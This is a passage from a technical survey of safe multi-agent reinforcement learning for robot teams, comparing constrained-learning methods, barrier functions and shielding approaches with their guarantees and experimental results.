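converge to the right answer when an algorithm applies it over and over.

A drawback of this definition is that every state in the controlled invariant set has a value of exactly zero, because the discounted terms shrink towards zero along a safe path. The function measures how bad a state is when a violation is unavoidable, but not how much margin a safe state has. This is harmless with exact computation, but a neural network has to distinguish zero from slightly negative values. Li and Azizan note that other ways of discounting are common and that their method extends to them.

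### Two policies for each agent

The team's controlled invariant set is not known in advance, so Li and Azizan's dual policy iteration learns it together with the task. They expect that computing the set first would work badly with neural networks, because the safety estimate would come from different situations from the ones the task policy visits. Each agent has a safety policy, which ignores reward, and a task policy, which is the one it will use.

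1. The algorithm computes the safety value of the current joint safety policy.
2. The agents take turns, in random order, to improve their safety policies. In each state, an agent picks the action that leads to the highest safety value, given its teammates' latest choices. The algorithm can repeat these two steps several times.
3. The algorithm works out the new controlled invariant set. Outside it, every agent's task policy copies its safety policy.
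4. Inside the set, the agents again take turns in random order. Each picks the action with the highest expected return, but only from actions that keep the team inside the set given what the others are doing.

Taking turns keeps the computation manageable, since ten robots with five actions each have to compare only 50 actions per state instead of every joint action.

Li and Azizan prove that an agent's teammates never leave it without a safe action in step 4. The safety values never fall from one iteration to the next, so what the team was doing safely before is still safe, and an agent can always keep its current action. For the same reason, the controlled invariant set never shrinks. The procedure does not need a safe starting policy, which the theorem behind MACPO assumes.

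The set the algorithm finds may be smaller than the largest possible one. Suppose two robots are carrying a load towards an edge and can stop it only if both pull back at once. If one pulls alone, the load still falls. Neither robot can improve the safety value by itself, so both keep their current actions, and the algorithm classes the state as lost although the team could have saved the load. In such states the agents only try to limit the damage.

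### What the equilibrium guarantees

Li and Azizan prove that the task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium. Writing $J$ for the team's objective and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$, this is a feasible joint policy $\pi^*$ such that

$$J(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) \le J(\pi^*)$$

for every agent $i$ and every policy $\pi_i$ that is feasible alongside $\pi^*_{-i}$. In other words, no agent can do better for the team by a safe change of its own.

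This guarantees safety, since a team that starts anywhere in the final controlled invariant set never leaves it. The guarantee about reward can be weak, as the example of the two robots at the narrow passage shows. Suppose B enters and A waits, for a reward of 1. If A also enters, they collide, which the constraint forbids. If B waits instead, the reward drops to 0. Neither robot can safely improve the reward by changing its own action alone, so B entering while A waits is a generalised Nash equilibrium. Sending only A would earn 3, but both robots would have to change their actions at the same time.

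The algorithm can easily get stuck with the lower reward. Suppose both robots begin by waiting. If A updates first, A enters and the team earns 3 from then on. If B updates first, B enters, A can no longer enter safely, and the team stays at 1 however long training continues. The update order is random, so each outcome has a probability of one half.

Li and Azizan call this result "person-by-person optimality". They explain that reaching the best joint policy usually requires either special structure, such as convexity, or updates over joint actions, which the method is designed to avoid. The reward a team loses this way depends on the task, and the theorem puts no limit on it.

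The theory also makes demanding assumptions: there are finitely many states and actions, every agent sees the full state, and the algorithm evaluates each policy exactly. The most restrictive assumption, in the version Li and Azizan first published in 2024, is that the dynamics are deterministic. A newer version of the paper allows random dynamics by considering the worst next state with nonzero probability. This is the natural extension, but it counts a state as unsafe if a strong enough gust could cause a collision there, however rare such gusts are. In the extreme case, the controlled invariant set is empty, and the algorithm maximises the safety value and ignores reward.

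### From exact values to neural networks

The practical algorithm, Multi-Agent Dual Actor-Critic (MADAC), replaces the exact values with neural networks. One pair of networks estimates future reward, and another pair estimates the safety value of the state that a joint action leads to, written $Q_h(s, \mathbf{a})$. The joint action is permissible if $Q_h \ge 0$. Continuous actions make it impossible to list all the permissible ones, so MADAC gives each agent a Lagrange multiplier that penalizes a negative $Q_h$.

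MADAC therefore brings back the kind of penalty that state-wise constraints were supposed to replace. Each agent has a single multiplier for all states, which is adjusted using the average of $Q_h$ over a batch of sampled states. Exact safety values are never positive, so safe states could not offset unsafe ones in that average, but the multiplier could also never decrease. Estimated values can be mistakenly positive in some states and offset real dangers in others. Li and Azizan acknowledge that MADAC does not in general inherit the strict guarantees of the exact method, but defend the theory as the source of its update rules.

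They tested it on three simulated robots, dividing each robot's joints among two to four agents and using five random seeds per task. A half-cheetah had to run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed of 2.5 or tilting its torso by more than 0.3. A two-legged walker had to stay upright and keep its speed below 1.5, and an ant had to avoid falling over or touching zigzag walls.

MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in all six tasks, with violations as low or lower. MAPPO-Lagrangian was about as safe as MADAC on the half-cheetah but broke the limits more often on the walker and the ant. MACPO did not fully learn to avoid violations even on the half-cheetah, the simplest robot. On the ant, MADAC earned about as much reward as HASAC, an unconstrained method, with far fewer violations.

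Some of MADAC's advantage in reward probably comes from HASAC, the method it is built on, which reuses old data. The two safe methods it was compared with belong to families that learn only from fresh data. On the ant tasks, HASAC earned far more reward than HAPPO, an unconstrained method that also learns only from fresh data. The comparison of violations is therefore more informative than the comparison of rewards. MADAC was also unsafe during training. On the half-cheetah, it first learned to run fast, heavily violating the speed limit, and only later slowed down.

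### Raising a target instead of a price

When the limit is zero, a multiplier can only rise. The multiplier scales the penalty's contribution to each policy update, so a large multiplier produces large, erratic updates, which Zhang and colleagues identify as the cause of the unstable training that follows. Their algorithm, Def-MARL, removes the multiplier by using the epigraph form, an old technique from optimisation.

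The idea is to fix a target $z$ for the return and ask whether any policy can reach it safely. Let $g(\pi) = \max_t\,(-h(s_t))$ be the worst violation along the path, so that $g \le 0$ means the path is safe throughout. (Def-MARL's published form minimises costs, so the signs are reversed here.) The agents solve an inner problem with no constraints,

$$\min_\pi \; \max\big\{\, g(\pi),\; z - J(\pi) \,\big\},$$

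in which the objective is whichever is worse, the violation or the shortfall from the target. If the minimum is zero or less, the target is safely within reach. The outer problem is to find the highest such $z$. Since $z$ is added to the return and does not multiply anything, a large value does not inflate the updates.

At the passage, let $g$ be 1 for a collision and $-1$ otherwise. With a target of 3, sending A alone gives $\max\{-1, 0\} = 0$, so the target is reachable. With a target of 4, sending A alone falls short by 1, and sending both robots violates the constraint by 1. No choice brings the maximum down to zero, so the highest reachable target is 3.

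The epigraph form can even free the team from the poor equilibrium. With a target of 3 and B entering alone, the objective equals the shortfall, which is 2. If A also enters, the shortfall disappears and the objective falls to 1, the size of the violation, so the move counts as an improvement. B can then wait, which brings the objective to 0. This escape requires a collision during training, though, and it depends on the scale of $h$. If a collision counted as 5, A would have no reason to move and the team would remain stuck.

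During training, the agents learn policies for many different targets. Once deployed, they have to choose a target themselves, without a central controller. Zhang and colleagues prove that they can, because the team's worst violation is the largest of the agents' individual worst violations, and each agent can estimate its own from local observations and messages. The formulation again assumes deterministic dynamics, and all agents must be of the same type.

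Zhang and colleagues report that Def-MARL was as safe as the most conservative competing method and performed as well as the most aggressive one, across eight tasks in two simulators with varying numbers of agents. It also used the same settings for every task, whereas the penalty and Lagrangian methods needed different settings for different tasks. This matters in practice because the right settings for a new task are not known beforehand. However, Def-MARL, like MADAC, uses a learned network to estimate future danger, so its zero-violation constraint is only as reliable as that network's estimates.

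### Barrier functions

Safety values summarise the entire future. Barrier functions, a standard tool in control theory, avoid looking ahead by restricting how quickly a system may approach danger. A barrier function $\varphi(s)$ is zero or more inside a region that contains only safe states. At every state, some available control must satisfy

$$\dot\varphi(s) + \alpha(\varphi(s)) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot\varphi$ is the rate of change of $\varphi$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Well inside the region, $\varphi$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so a system that obeys the condition never leaves.

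Suppose a robot can set its speed directly, $\varphi$ is its distance from a wall in metres, and $\alpha(\varphi) = \varphi$ per second. The robot may approach the wall at up to 4 m/s from 4 metres away and up to 1 m/s from 1 metre away. If its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s², however, distance is no longer a valid barrier function, because the rule would permit 10 m/s from 10 metres away, and stopping from that speed takes 25 metres.

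Finding a function that accounts for such limits is the hard part, and it is harder for teams. The usual approach uses one barrier function for each pair of agents. A robot surrounded by neighbours may then have no control input within its motors' limits that satisfies all the conditions at once.

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) learns the barrier function with a graph neural network, which accepts any number of neighbours as input. Every agent applies the same function to itself and whatever is within its sensing radius. A neighbour's influence falls to zero at the edge of that radius, so the function does not jump when a new neighbour comes into range. The main theorem, which depends on this smoothness, is that a single valid function of this kind certifies the safety of a team of any size, provided that the team starts inside the safe region and every agent's control satisfies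 the condition.

The training labels come from simulation. The program starts from a state and runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The starting state counts as safe only if the agent stays safe throughout. This excludes states where a robot is already moving too fast to stop and would crash within those steps. The network then learns to give safe states positive values and unsafe states negative values, and to satisfy the barrier condition in between.

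For the actions, GCBF+ starts from a simple controller that steers each agent to its goal and ignores collisions. A solver finds the smallest change to the whole team's controls that satisfies the barrier condition:

$$\min_{u} \sum_i \lVert u_i - u_i^{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot\varphi_i + \alpha(\varphi_i) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every agent } i.$$

Here $u_i^{\text{nom}}$ is the simple controller's output. The solver needs information about the whole team, so Zhang and colleagues use it only in training, where each agent learns to imitate its share of the solution from local observations. GCBF+ has no shared reward to maximise, so it is better described as related to cooperative reinforcement learning than as an example of it.

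In tests without obstacles, policies trained with 8 agents controlled more than 1,000. Zhang and colleagues report that their method outperformed leading reinforcement learning methods by up to 40% with 1,024 agents, and hand-crafted barrier functions by up to 20% with up to 256 agents. In crowded two-dimensional settings, over 95% of agents succeeded, compared with about 20% under the group's earlier version. With more realistic nonlinear dynamics, over 55% succeeded, compared with under 10% for the earlier version.

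A success rate of 55% falls far short of certifying safety. The theorem applies to a function that satisfies the condition in every state, but training checks only sampled states, none of which contained a thousand agents. The theorem explains why a function learned on a small team might work on a large one, but it doesn't show that this particular network satisfies the condition.

### A fixed controller under a learned planner

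Guo and colleagues use a fixed controller to keep agents safe, rather than learning safe behaviour. In their two-level method, HMM, a learned policy gives each agent a nearby waypoint every eight time steps, and the controller steers the agent towards it while keeping it safe, much as a shield would.

The fixed controller works on a constraint manifold, a surface of safe points. For each nearby robot or obstacle, the controller keeps a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$, which records how much room is left. Safety then becomes an equation, $c = h(s) - \mu = 0$, since $h$ cannot be negative if it equals $\mu$. (Guo and colleagues use the opposite sign for $h$.) The controller chooses the agent's control $u$ and the rate of change of the slack, $u_\mu$, together:

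$$\begin{bmatrix} u \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J^\dagger \psi \;-\; \kappa J^\dagger c \;+\; T u_{\text{ref}}.$$

The drift $\psi$ is the part of the change in $c$ that the agent does not control, including its neighbours' movements. The matrix $J$ describes how the controls affect $c$, and $J^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse. The first term cancels the drift, and the second corrects any error that has built up, with $\kappa > 0$ setting how fast. The third is the desired control $u_{\text{ref}}$ after $T$ removes everything that would affect $c$. If $J$ has full rank, the three terms give $\dot c = -\kappa c$, so an agent that starts with $c = 0$ keeps $c = 0$ and stays safe.

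The constraint itself allows for braking. The distance to a neighbour must exceed a safety radius plus a margin

$$\delta = d_0 + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $d_0$ is a small constant, and $a$ is the available deceleration, which doubles for two agents because both can brake. For the robots in the corridor at 4 m/s, the closing speed is 8 m/s and the joint deceleration 4 m/s², which gives the same 8 metres as before.

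Guo and colleagues prove that the whole team stays safe if every agent does this and several conditions hold. Each agent's controls must affect only its own motion, through known equations. Each agent must observe the positions and velocities of everything nearby. Some control within the motors' limits must satisfy the equation. The number of constraints at their limit must not exceed the number of control inputs, so a robot on a flat floor with two inputs can handle two close neighbours at once but has no guarantee with three. A further condition seems to be missing, because the margin depends on the closing speed, so its rate of change depends on the neighbour's acceleration, which an agent cannot determine from positions and velocities.

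The simulated tests used three agents and three to six obstacles. The safe rate is the percentage of agents that stayed safe for the whole run, and the success rate is the percentage that also reached their goals.

| Task | Safe, controller only | Success, controller only | Safe, with learned planner | Success, with learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 97.6 | 49.2 | 99.8 | 87.3 |
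| Reach individual goals | 98.8 | 71.0 | 99.7 | 71.9 |
| Form a line | 96.9 | 48.2 | 99.7 | 85.8 |
| Bicycle-like vehicles | 97.2 | 54.7 | 98.6 | 64.7 |
| Drones, linear model | 99.6 | 42.9 | 99.8 | 93.7 |
| Drones, nonlinear model | 98.6 | 94.9 | 99.9 | 99.2 |

Safety was high from the start of training, because the controller does not depend on what the planner has learned. It stayed close to 100% when Guo and colleagues increased the number of agents or obstacles to as many as 21 on a map of the same size.

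The remaining violations, under 2%, come from small departures from the theory. The proof assumes continuous time, but the program acts in discrete steps. Each agent considers only its three nearest neighbours, sometimes has more active constraints than inputs, and has to estimate what the others are doing. As a result, the simulated agents had a low average rate of violations instead of the safety at every moment that the proof guarantees. With bicycle-like vehicles, about one agent in seventy had an accident or came too close to one, which is more than a budget of 0.01 per agent would allow.

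### Caution, and the need for a model

In three of the six tasks in the table, fewer than half the agents reached their goals safely with the controller alone. This supports the complaint that control methods make agents overcautious.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to poor coordination, and their results largely support this explanation. Adding the planner without changing the safety rules more than doubled the success rate of the linear drones. It also raised the safe rate, presumably because better routes lead to fewer difficult situations. But for agents with individual goals, the planner added only one percentage point and more than a quarter still failed, so poor coordination cannot be the whole explanation.

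In GCBF+, Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective. Their earlier version trained agents both to imitate the goal-seeking controller and to satisfy the barrier condition. These aims conflict near an obstacle, and a fixed weighting between them makes the agents too cautious or too reckless. GCBF+ removes the conflict by training agents to imitate the solver's corrected controls, which are already safe. This addresses caution that comes from badly designed training, but not caution that comes from a barrier function that marks off too small a region. Li and Azizan address the latter by enlarging the controlled invariant set during training, which gives the agents more freedom to earn reward.

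MADAC and Def-MARL train on sampled experience, so they avoid the other common objection to such methods, which is that they need a model of how the system moves. They do need a graded measure of danger $h$, because a signal that only records whether a collision has happened gives no warning as the robots get closer. They also give up the guarantee. HMM keeps the guarantee, within its assumptions, by relying on known equations of motion. Its fixed formula takes little compute, and training took about 9 hours, compared with an estimated 137 hours for a barrier-function controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step.

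None of these methods both works without a model and has a proof that covers the running program. This may not matter much for drones and wheeled robots, because engineers know their equations well. It matters more when robots touch things. Guo and colleagues concede that HMM is poorly suited to handling or transporting objects. That includes carrying the shared payload, where the team's safety depends on more than the distances between its members.

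## Safety enforced by a separate checked layer

Guo and colleagues' fixed controller is one example of a broader approach that leaves the learned policy free to seek reward and relies on a separate component to prevent harm. The argument for this approach is that engineers can check a small component with an explicit rule on its own, while a large neural network is very hard to verify. The guarantee does not depend on what the policy has learned, so it still holds after engineers retrain or replace the policy.

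### Accidents too rare to learn from

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argued for this separation with a calculation about rare accidents. Suppose that overtaking ends in an accident with probability $p$. An accident earns a reward of $-r$, and any other outcome earns between $-1$ and $1$. Accidents then lower the expected reward by $pr$. If $pr$ is tiny, a reckless policy that overtakes more often can score higher than a careful one, so $r$ has to be at least about $1/p$. But at $r = 1/p$, the variance of the reward $R$ is

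$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \;\ge\; pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \;\approx\; \frac{1}{p}.$$

If one manoeuvre in a billion ends in an accident, the variance of the reward is about a billion, compared with at most 1 without accidents. Estimating the expected reward with a standard error of 0.1 would take about a hundred billion manoeuvres, and the learner needs a billion on average to see even one accident. The usual way to reduce the variance is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this estimate would be just as noisy.

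A budget on expected cost has the same problem. If the budget is one accident per billion episodes, a policy that exceeds it tenfold still has only one accident per hundred million, so the observed cost is almost always zero whether or not the policy meets the budget.

The argument applies less strongly to agents that can learn from near misses. A graded measure of danger, such as the distance to the next car, lets them do this, and a simulator can also start episodes in dangerous situations. These techniques help an agent learn to drive carefully, but they do not show that its accident rate is as low as one in a billion.

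Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore split the driving policy in two. The learned part chooses "desires", which are a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. The other part, which is not learned, plans the car's path for the next second as ten points a tenth of a second apart. It picks the path that best fits the desires, subject to the hard constraints that the car stays on the road and away from wherever another car is predicted to be at nearly the same time.

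The hard constraints are only as reliable as the predictions of what other drivers will do, so a wrong prediction can still cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the method in a simulated double merge, in which cars from two roads cross into each other's lanes. They used proprietary software and call the test a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. Drivers do not share a reward, so this is not a cooperative game, but the calculation about rare accidents applies equally to a team.

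### Computing the safe actions

The planner's constraints were written by hand for one car, whereas shielding computes the safe actions from a rule and a model. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Ingy ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, extends the technique from one agent to several. Shielding has four steps.

1. The designers write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" ($\square$) and "next" to ordinary logic. A ban on collisions is $\square\,\neg\text{collision}$. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks events and registers any breach.
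2. The designers also supply a coarse model of the environment, which only has to cover what matters for safety. For two robots in a corridor, this can be the distance between them and how each joint action changes it.
3. A solver treats the model and the rule as a game in which the environment moves and the team responds with a joint action. Starting from all the states that satisfy the rule, it removes any state from which the environment can force the team out of the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states are the winning region.
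4. While the agents act, a monitor checks each joint action. If the action keeps the team in the winning region, it goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' choices as possible, and penalises the agents whose choices it changed.

The winning region is the same kind of set as Li and Azizan's controlled invariant set, but the solver computes it exactly, before training begins.

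At the narrow passage, the shield can replace (1,1) with either (1,0) or (0,1). Both replacements change one robot's choice, so changing as few choices as possible doesn't settle which to use. One gives the team a reward of 3 and the other a reward of 1. The shield guarantees safety either way, but the robots still have to learn which one should go.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compared shields with penalties on four grid maps, each with two robots. Under independent Q-learning, where each robot learns the value of its own actions and ignores the other, raising the penalty for collisions did not reliably prevent them. On two maps, it led the robots to give up on reaching their targets. CQ-learning, a better algorithm, takes the other robot into account where conflicts arise. It still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions after training, depending on the map. Adding a central shield reduced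 collisions to zero on every map and raised the reward on three of the four.

The central shield checks the joint actions of the whole team, so the computation needed to construct it grows exponentially with the number of agents. On these maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two robots. Their alternative, the factored shield, divides the map into blocks and gives each block its own shield. To cross a border, a robot must request to leave one shield and join the next. If either shield denies the request, the robot stays where it is.

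A factored shield's size depends on how many robots it can handle at once, not on the total number. If each robot has five ordinary actions plus "join" and "leave", a shield for up to three robots must cover $7^3 = 343$ joint actions, compared with nearly ten million for a central shield over ten robots. The drawback is that robots sometimes have to wait at borders. On one map, the average reward was 38 with factored shields and 74 with a central shield.

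With four agents moving in open space, factored shields prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, the agents collided about 207 times in one scenario and 14,419 times in another, although in the second they earned more reward than the shielded agents. The designers had to choose the blocks by hand. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* avoids fixed blocks by using dynamic shields, which merge and split as the situation changes.

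### Keeping an emergency stop available

Model predictive shielding checks safety before each step instead of computing a winning region in advance. It simulates the agents taking their proposed actions and then switching to a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. The agents may take the proposed actions if the backup policy would still bring them all to rest without a collision.

The two robots in the earlier corridor example are 10 metres apart, each moving at 4 m/s, and need 8 metres between them to stop. Suppose the learned policy never brakes and the shield checks every tenth of a second. The gap closes by 0.8 metres per step, so it is 8.4 metres after two steps. A third step would leave 7.6 metres, which is too little, so the shield brakes after the second step and the robots stop 0.4 metres apart.

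A simple version for teams switches every agent to the backup as soon as any agent is in danger. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) switches only the agents that need it. The algorithm starts with every agent on its learned policy and simulates the result. It moves the agents that could not recover to the backup, then simulates again, because one agent's braking can endanger another. In the paper's example, the middle robot of three brakes for an obstacle. The robot on its right then has to brake too, to avoid hitting it, while the robot on the left stays on its learned policy. If the algorithm runs out of agents to switch without finding a safe combination, it moves the whole team to the backup. The previous step ensured that this would be safe.

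By induction, a team that starts in a recoverable state stays safe forever. The proof assumes known, deterministic dynamics and a backup that can keep the team safe indefinitely. Such a backup is easy to provide for wheeled robots, which can stop, but harder for a fixed-wing aircraft.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) object in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that this method does not scale because the shield is centralised. The computation seems manageable, since each round switches at least one more agent to the backup, so the number of simulations grows only in proportion to the size of the team. Communication is the more serious difficulty, because one computer must receive the current state of every agent and send back its decisions before each step.

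### When no action is safe

A safety layer is another central component, which corrects continuous actions by moving them as little as possible. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, place one after the agents' policy networks. It uses a learned linear model to predict how a joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $x$ will change each safety measure $c_j$:

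$$c_j(x') \approx c_j(x) + g_j(x)^\top \mathbf{a}.$$

Here $x'$ is the next state, and $g_j$ is a small network trained beforehand on random movements. The layer searches for the joint action closest to the proposed action $\Pi(x)$ that keeps every prediction below its limit $C_j$.

Because the layer looks only one step ahead, the agents can still reach states with no safe action. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues therefore allow each limit to give way by an amount $\epsilon_j \ge 0$, at a price $\rho$:

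$$\min_{\mathbf{a},\,\epsilon}\; \lVert \mathbf{a} - \Pi(x) \rVert^2 + \rho \sum_j \epsilon_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j(x) + g_j(x)^\top \mathbf{a} \le C_j + \epsilon_j.$$

If a safe action exists and $\rho$ is larger than every Lagrange multiplier of the original problem, the soft version returns the same action as the hard one, because relaxing a constraint would raise the penalty by more than it lowers the rest of the objective. If no safe action exists, the hard version has no solution and the layer cannot correct the proposed action, while the soft version still returns an action that keeps the predicted violations small.

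Three simulated agents, each with its own reward, had to reach their targets without colliding. Under normal conditions, both versions of the layer prevented all collisions. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues then added random disturbances after each step and, in a separate test, let episodes begin in unsafe positions. The table gives the average number of collisions over 8,000 training episodes, across ten seeds.

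| | No safety layer | Hard constraints | Soft constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random disturbances** | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |
| **Unsafe starting positions** | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |

The hard version had no solution at some point in 56.7% of episodes with disturbances and 20.9% of those with unsafe starts, so it gave much less protection than the soft version, which permits some violations of the constraint. Even the soft version allowed about one collision every two episodes, possibly in part because the training algorithm adds exploration noise after the layer has corrected the action, so the agents' actual actions differ slightly from the corrected ones.

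### Permissions without communication

A central shield or safety layer needs every agent's proposed action before any agent moves. Agents that cannot communicate need separate action masks, which list the actions each agent may currently take. The simplest safe mask permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agents do. At the passage, both masks then permit only "wait", and the team's reward is 0 instead of 3.

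In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) use a less restrictive method that splits a central shield into individual ones. The method starts with a joint action known to be safe and adds actions to the agents' masks, keeping each addition only if every combination of allowed actions remains safe. Each agent must also be able to track the shield's state from what it observes.

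Suppose the method starts with both robots waiting at the passage. If it considers A first, it lets A enter and can then no longer let B enter, so the best reward is 3. If it considers B first, the best reward is 1. The reward the team loses therefore depends on which permissions the method grants, and safety alone does not determine those permissions.

Melcer and colleagues report that decentralised shields performed comparably to central ones in several tasks. In a later poster, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation in grid tasks, including one where the agents have momentum. Without the shield, there were thousands of collisions during training.

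These shields still required all agents to observe the same information, which physical robots rarely do. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) set out to remove this requirement in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, and *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) continues work on the problem.

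### Contracts between agents

If B reliably waits, A can safely enter. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) bases a method on this observation and illustrates it with two agents that have the same three safe joint actions as the robots at the passage.

A contract gives each agent a local obligation, written in temporal logic, such as "B always waits". Together, the obligations must imply the team's safety rule. Each agent may assume that the others will meet their obligations, which could make the reasoning circular if A's obligation depends on B's and B's on A's. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by ordering the agents so that each relies only on those before it, as when each car in a line relies on the cars ahead. Adalat and colleagues allow circular dependence but check all the obligations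 together.

The check works on combined states $x$, which record both the environment and the status of every obligation. It begins with the set $W$ of all such states and repeatedly replaces $W$ with

$$\mathcal{T}(W) = \big\{x : \text{no obligation is broken, and some masks } R^1 \times \dots \times R^n \text{ keep the team in } W\big\}.$$

The masks must work for every combination of actions they permit and every possible next state. When the set stops shrinking, the contract is certified if the set still contains the starting state. Each agent then receives its own mask and needs no communication while acting, provided it can work out that mask from its own observations.

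At the passage, the contract "B always waits" gives A both actions and B only "wait", so the team can earn 3. "A always waits" is equally safe but allows only 1. Since certification cannot tell which is better, Adalat and colleagues build a library of certified contracts and choose among them with a bandit algorithm, a standard way to select from options with unknown payoffs. The agents train under one contract for a few episodes, and the algorithm then picks the contract $C$ with the highest

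$$\hat\mu_C + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log(1 + N)}{N_C}},$$

where $\hat\mu_C$ is the average team return under $C$, with recent blocks of episodes weighted more, $N_C$ is the weighted number of blocks spent on it, and $N$ is the total for all contracts. The second term favours contracts with little recent data, and $\beta$ sets how strongly.

Changing the contract changes several agents' masks at once, so the team can escape the poor equilibrium in which B enters and A waits. This escape does not require a collision, unlike the one under the epigraph form. The search is safe because every contract in the library is certified and the team switches only between episodes. Adalat and colleagues prove that the best safe policy remains available if some contract in the library permits it, but they do not prove that the bandit will find that contract.

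The experiments cover six environments: trains on a single track, grid routing, cooperative foraging, a warehouse, a line of cars, and a task with doors and pressure plates. In the last, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal, and the runner must always have a way back. Because a holder might step off, ordinary masks keep the runner away from the doors altogether. A contract that obliges the holders to stay until the runner reaches the goal makes the crossing safe.

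The comparison covered 15 algorithm variants with three seeds each. In the environments where ordinary separate shields worked, contracts earned more reward than those shields and approached the reward of a shielded central controller. Certified contracts could also enforce the safety rule in the warehouse, grid-routing and pressure-plate tasks, where no set of ordinary separate masks could.

These results show that contracts can recover coordination that ordinary masks rule out, but they are weaker evidence that a program can find good contracts by itself. The designers supplied the vocabulary for the promises, including facts such as whether a holder has left its plate. In the pressure-plate task, the search considered two contracts and certified one, so the bandit had no choice to make. In other tasks it considered up to 12,001 and certified between 16 and 390. The reported training times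 exclude the time needed to build the library. Some of the rules, such as the ban on failed attempts to pick up food, concern efficiency more than harm.

### The model and the number of agents

The main objection to separate safety layers is that they depend on the accuracy of their models. In the grid experiments, the shield's model matches the simulator by construction, so the absence of collisions confirms that the program implements the theorem correctly but does not show how it would perform on a robot whose wheels slip. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' disturbance test comes closer to showing this, and collisions with its hard layer rose from zero to more than 100,000. That layer used an approximate learned model and looked only one step ahead, so a shield with a verified winning region might do better. But the proof for such a shield also fails if the robots can move in ways that the model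 excludes.

Shields have an advantage here over methods that need accurate equations. A shield's model can be coarse and omit probabilities, as long as it includes every possible outcome. For example, engineers can add wheel slip to the model without knowing how often it occurs. The shield then forbids more actions and may have no winning region left, as with Li and Azizan's worst-case treatment of random dynamics.

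Learning the shield from data avoids the need for a model but gives up the strict guarantee. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, does this without a supplied model or safety rule, for cooperative teams whose members all see the full state. In *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, Melcer claims complete prevention of violations only where a model is available, and otherwise aims to make the agents as safe as possible.

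The other half of the objection is that the number of joint states grows rapidly with the number of agents. Two robots on a grid of 100 squares can be arranged in 9,900 ways, and ten robots in about $6 \times 10^{19}$. Splitting a shield into local masks lets agents act without communicating, but the designers still have to check the whole team beforehand. Contracts do not avoid this, because the combined state includes the environment and every agent's obligation. Adalat and colleagues used only two or three learning agents in their tests.

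Factored shields scale better because each checks only the robots in one block of the map, and MAMPS scales better because it simulates only the current situation. Dividing the map works for collisions because distant robots cannot collide. It would not work for several robots carrying one payload, or for controllers that jointly determine the voltage on a line, because each agent's safe actions depend on what all the others are doing.

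## Who is responsible for a constraint on the whole team

When several robots carry one payload, no robot can decide alone whether its next move is safe. A designer who wants to put a cost budget on such a team must choose who holds it. An individual limit, as in MACPO, applies to one agent's own cost, while a team limit $l$ applies to the cost of everyone's joint behaviour:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big] \le l.$$

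In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) write that multi-agent research usually sets limits for individual agents. They consider this the wrong choice for cooperative teams, because a collision between two agents can make the whole team fail.

### Splitting a budget

If the team's cost is the sum of the agents' costs, individual limits that add up to the team limit $l$ guarantee that the team meets it. But they can also rule out good plans. Suppose two warehouse robots may together spend 10 minutes per shift in a corridor where people walk. Most of A's deliveries are on the far side, so the best plan needs 8 minutes for A and 2 for B. An equal split of 5 minutes each forbids this plan, although it meets the team limit. A has to drop deliveries while 3 of B's minutes go unused. If the robots are interchangeable, they can swap routes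 on alternate shifts and average 5 minutes each, but not if only A can lift the heavy boxes.

A designer who knew the best plan could set limits of 8 and 2. But finding that plan means solving much of the problem before the agents start learning, and the best split may change from one shift to the next. *Preallocation and Planning under Stochastic Resource Constraints* points out that separating agents who share a constraint always introduces some error, because an agent cannot respond to chance events that affect only the others.

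Ono and Williams's *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* uses a market to divide the budget. It presents a planning algorithm for teams that must keep the probability of breaking mission constraints below a set level. In the corridor, a market could put a price on minutes and raise it until the two robots' combined demand was no more than 10. The price would then act as the Lagrange multiplier of the team limit.

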